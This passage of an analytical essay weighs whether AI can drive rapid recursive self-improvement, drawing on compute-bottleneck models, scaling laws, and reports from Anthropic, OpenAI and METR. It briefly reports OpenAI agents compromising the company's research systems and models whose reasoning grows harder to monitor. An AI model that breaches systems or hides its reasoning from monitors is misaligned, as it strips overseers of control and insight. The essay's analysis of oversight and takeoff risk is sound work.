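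The data behind *r* are weak in other ways. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, but language model developers also use ideas from other fields, and companies keep much of their work secret. Software and computing power improved together, so some of the gains researchers credit to software may have come from more computing power. Most estimates also ignore improvements in post-training and scaffolds, so the true value of *r* could be higher.

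Another problem is that the model includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute very little to AI research. A more capable AI might contribute far more than a larger number of mediocre ones, in which case the usual estimates of *r* are too low.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth. They assumed that software efficiency tripled each year while OpenAI's research inputs, a mixture of computing power and staff, grew about 3.2-fold. This puts *r* just below 1. But Epoch AI now guesses that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Using those figures in the same calculation gives a central value of 2 for *r* and a range of 0.6 to 3.4. Progress would slow considerably at the bottom of that range and accelerate explosively at the top.

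Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require full automation. They estimate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. From what AI companies report about their engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that AI was not yet producing a self-sustaining acceleration in mid-2026.

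### When researchers have to wait for computers

Full automation would create an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If an AI as good as an expert needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, but even two million is far more than any AI company employs.

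These researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, and running them would use up some of it. Suppose that each new result takes one week of thinking and one week of computing, one after the other. Let L be the amount of research labor and C the amount of computing for experiments, each as a multiple of today's. Then output, also as a multiple of today's, is

2 / (1/L + 1/C).

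With the same computers, output rises 1.8-fold with ten times as many researchers and 1.998-fold with a thousand times as many. Adding more researchers can never more than double output, because every result still takes a week of computing. This is Amdahl's law again, with computing as the part that nobody has sped up.

The ceiling exists because researchers in this example can't replace computing. If they could, they might spend longer on each design and run fewer tests. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much output rises when only the number of researchers increases, assuming labor and computing start out equally important.

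| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 (the example above) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 266-fold |

If σ is below 1, there is a limit to progress that no number of researchers can overcome. If it is 1 or more, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of computing, though perhaps very inefficiently.

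Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. In their main model, researchers can easily substitute for computing power. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, their estimate of σ falls to about zero, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing power. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called these findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues described the evidence as mixed.

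Better software doesn't automatically solve this problem. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, companies can use the savings to train a more capable one. A realistic test of the next method then has to be just as large as before. Experiments accounted for about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Even if σ is 1, which means there is no absolute ceiling, a shortage of computing power can prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input, so holding computing power fixed cuts the effective *r* to about a third of its value. All of their estimates of *r* then fall below 1. The value of 2 that I calculated above using Epoch AI's faster rate of software progress would fall to about 0.7.

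Epoch AI also argues that if the biggest gains from ideas like the transformer appear only in larger training runs, software progress will slow when training runs stop growing.

Computing power is not fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a company with better AI can earn more money to buy them. In the example with endless researchers, output would then grow 3.3-fold a year too. That is fast, but it depends on factories and power stations, which take much longer to improve than software. Two members of the group wrote in a July note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

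### Predicting results without explaining them

The compute bottleneck matters less when the AIs better understand what they are improving, because a researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Suppose the endless researchers learn to rule out most bad ideas in advance, so that each useful result takes a tenth as much computing. This is equivalent to having ten times as many computers, and it raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 20. Predictive self-understanding would remove the ceiling, because the AIs wouldn't need experiments to find out what a change does.

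The AIs don't need to explain why something works to make such predictions. The best example is scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and its computing budget grow. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

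error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text.

DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same amount of computing. The team trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Epoch AI lists this better balance between model size and training text as one of the two largest gains in efficiency. The researchers found this balance without being able to explain what any particular weight in either model was for.

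Chan and colleagues cite both sets of scaling laws as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and they think more research might improve these predictions. AIs may be able to help, since in some situations they are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But a single improvement in prediction isn't enough to sustain an acceleration. If experiments become ten times as expensive, researchers have to get ten times as much from each one to keep the same pace.

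Formulas that nobody can explain can also mislead. The 2020 scaling laws led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and correcting the mistake took hundreds of new training runs. Lambert also points out that a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a more useful model.

Small experiments are least reliable for new ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can also make a good idea look useless. Training models to reason step by step, or training them on people's ratings of their answers, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2. Both became very important for larger models, and an AI that tested its ideas only on small models might have discarded them.

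## What the record of AI companies shows

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over much of the work of building AI. This is the best test so far of whether a system must fully understand its own design to improve it. The test is valid only if nobody involved, human or AI, fully understood the models, and if AI sped up progress. There is little doubt that nobody fully understood them, but the speedup is harder to establish, mainly because AI companies keep the best evidence secret.

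### Nobody can fully explain the models

Anthropic's interpretability researchers write on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where they publish their work, that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. For years, their main aim was to break a network down into components that people could interpret, then describe how those components interact to produce the model's behavior. This would have come close to what Yudkowsky called holonic understanding.

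In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it had proven difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The interpretability team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors that use these translations. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

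Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's example was a study of whether a Claude model could recognize a test. Adding a pattern to the network's activity, much as Lindsey did in the injection experiments, worked better than more complex methods. So researchers can sometimes change what a model does without fully understanding how it works.

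These decisions don't show that a full explanation is impossible, since safety problems in current models had also become more urgent and both teams wanted results they could use. Models don't seem able to give a full explanation either, or the researchers would presumably have asked them for it.

In one respect, AI models are becoming harder to understand. People can follow some of a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The complexity brake predicts this growing difficulty, but it also predicts slower progress.

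### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, it gave figures on how much of its own work it had handed to its models. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Other measures rose sharply too, though each has an obvious weakness:

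| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Research staff's estimates of their output in March 2026 | 4 times what they could do without AI | People tend to overestimate this |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | From 26% to 76% in six months | Another Claude judged success |
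| Speedup Claude achieved on a small training program | From 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |

The staff estimates are probably the least reliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answers and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

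Much of what Claude does at Anthropic is trial and selection. In the test with the small training program, it rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass fixed checks for correctness. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, while a person would have needed two or three days. Claude needed a good knowledge of computer systems to do this, but didn't need to know why the models in those training jobs behave as they do.

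Claude has also done research with more freedom. In April, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is a common risk of relying on small experiments.

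Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. To test whether Claude was getting better at it, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions were judged better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

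Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Anthropic also shows signs of comprehension debt, although it is one of the companies best placed to avoid it. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

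### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced that month in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

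Until June, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours in total than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot over the same period, so it's hard to say how many of the extra experiments were due to AI.

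The word "intern" seems about right. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Agents wrote more of everything in August than in January, including code and reports on training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Similarly, when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, they found that the agents were good at engineering but had poor judgment.

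OpenAI's researchers also ask one another for technical help less often, because agents are good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. One team has stopped holding office hours, where it used to help colleagues with their experiments. This is a modest change, but a company can remove this sort of bottleneck without anyone understanding a model's weights.

### What METR found at Anthropic

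A company can double its code output and working hours without improving its models any faster, so METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

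The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

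The estimate depends on how one analyzes the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. It also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

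METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

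Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters most for predicting a takeoff, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's conclusion is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a published result. It still deserves some weight, because METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and to publish its overall conclusions.

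According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

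### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from larger training runs, and only the software side has sped up. Suppose software used to supply a fraction *s* of all progress and now improves *x* times as fast. For the total to double, s·x + (1 − s) must equal 2, so x = 1 + 1/s. If software supplied half of the progress, it must now improve three times as fast. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
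2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing matter equally, and one can partly replace the other (the case where σ is 1), output rises with the square root of labor. A speedup of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes still more labor to keep the same pace. This brings the figure to perhaps 10.

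Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about 12. People are bad at estimating this, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Cotra's calculation supports both sides. A tenfold speedup of researchers would have only doubled progress, which is the kind of friction Lambert expected. But even this gain would be hard to explain if computing were as strict a bottleneck as in the earlier example, where unlimited labor couldn't quite double research output. So if METR is right, AI labor has replaced some computing at Anthropic, or AI has reduced the amount of computing that experiments need.

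If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year, though Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in mid-2026 that the feedback from better AI to better research was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Both could be right about 2026, because AI can help enough to double the pace of progress even if each improvement in AI does not yet add enough help to keep the pace rising.

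### OpenAI's prediction errors

OpenAI's record uses a different measure, the prediction error of its base models, which are the networks before further training turns them into assistants. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published it in November. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict text. He calls this training a "much simpler and less interpretable process". If he is right, the most important improvements come from a process whose products nobody can explain.

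The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of their errors as logarithms: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%.

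Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026, the error fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in error normally takes more computing than the last. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining still has room to improve.

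This doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole is seven times as fast. The steeper line covers only about nine months, and a model that gets better at predicting OpenAI's code may not improve as much at other things. The measure also misses advances that don't lower a model's prediction error, such as letting it reason step by step.

The record also doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that OpenAI expected most of AI's contribution to come later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

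Jared Kaplan, who helped discover scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, described a similar pattern at his company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of that number had typically been too high. This makes it less likely that larger training runs explain Anthropic's faster progress. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need far more of it to work out how to train a model than to train the final version.

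### What kind of self-improvement this is

No program in these cases read and rewrote its own weights. Claude writes training code, prepares data, and runs experiments alongside Anthropic's staff and many copies of itself. A later training run uses the results to produce a successor with new weights, which helps with the next round. People and models together use all the methods that were supposed to make full understanding unnecessary: they improve one component at a time, as AlphaEvolve did with Gemini's kernels, test changes they can't explain, and divide up the work.

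If METR is right that AI causes most of the acceleration, this is still a weak form of recursive self-improvement. It goes beyond an AI improving its own scaffold, because each round produces a new network. Yudkowsky expected true recursive self-improvement to appear only after an AI had significant holonic understanding of itself, but current models have sped up their own development with much less. He could reply that a doubling falls far short of the hard takeoff he had in mind, and that going further may require the understanding that models lack. There isn't enough evidence yet to tell whether it does.

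The people and models did understand a lot. They could read the training code, they knew what the chips were doing, and they could use scaling laws to predict roughly what a larger run would achieve. The record is evidence against the claim that self-improvement requires full understanding, but it offers little evidence about how far a system could get with hardly any understanding.

Poor understanding can also delay a company's work without preventing it from finding improvements, an effect that the capacity argument doesn't predict. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. It temporarily shut down a service that it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted work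 on that model further. OpenAI could presumably have avoided some of this delay if it had been able to predict what its agents would do.

In the week after the August restrictions, the number of chips running experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The delay was smaller than it might seem, because researchers moved most of the spare computing to other models and the total hardly changed. Even so, people noticed a problem, stopped some of the work and changed the rules, which they would have no time to do in a hard takeoff.

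### Why people still disagree

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. By that November, Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, also expected very rapid progress.

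Patel's main reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence of what AI can do with a good evaluator, since a proof checker can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. AI research has good evaluators for some tasks, such as making a kernel faster, but nothing comparable for deciding which research direction is worth a year of work. METR's evidence has the same limitation, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers.

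Evaluators are also running out of tests that are hard enough for the most capable models. In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its test could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. This makes it harder for outsiders to see a takeoff coming. It could also slow a takeoff if companies can no longer tell which of two very capable models is better.

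Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If people did only the 5% of research hours spent choosing directions, then by Amdahl's law research could still go up to 20 times as fast. But a bad choice of direction can waste all the work that follows, so the 5% figure probably understates how much judgment matters.

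The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He had explained some of his reasons in essays for Epoch AI in 2025. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argued that software alone is unlikely to produce an explosion, because research also needs computing power and data that extra thinking can't easily replace. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett argued that automating ordinary work will matter more to the economy than automating research. These objections would apply even to an AI that fully understood itself, because they concern compute and the wider economy.

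The technology writer Ramez Naam and the economics writer Noah Smith also doubted the speed or the importance of AI's self-improvement in the fall of 2026. Naam had already defended a version of this view in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), and that older argument comes closest to being about understanding. He pointed out that companies such as Intel already used thousands of engineers and powerful computers to design better computers, and that this had produced steady growth without an explosion. He thought the difficulty of designing a greater intelligence might rise faster than the designers' intelligence. This is the complexity brake again, and its strength depends on the returns to research, *r*. If METR's estimate is right, AI has so far added effort faster than the problems have become harder, at least at Anthropic.

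Economic doubts can be right even if AI research speeds up enormously. Anthropic expects that if AI research were fully automated, most people would feel the effects only as fast as slower processes allow. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researcher is. That is a good reason to expect medicine to change slowly, but the models could keep improving in the meantime.
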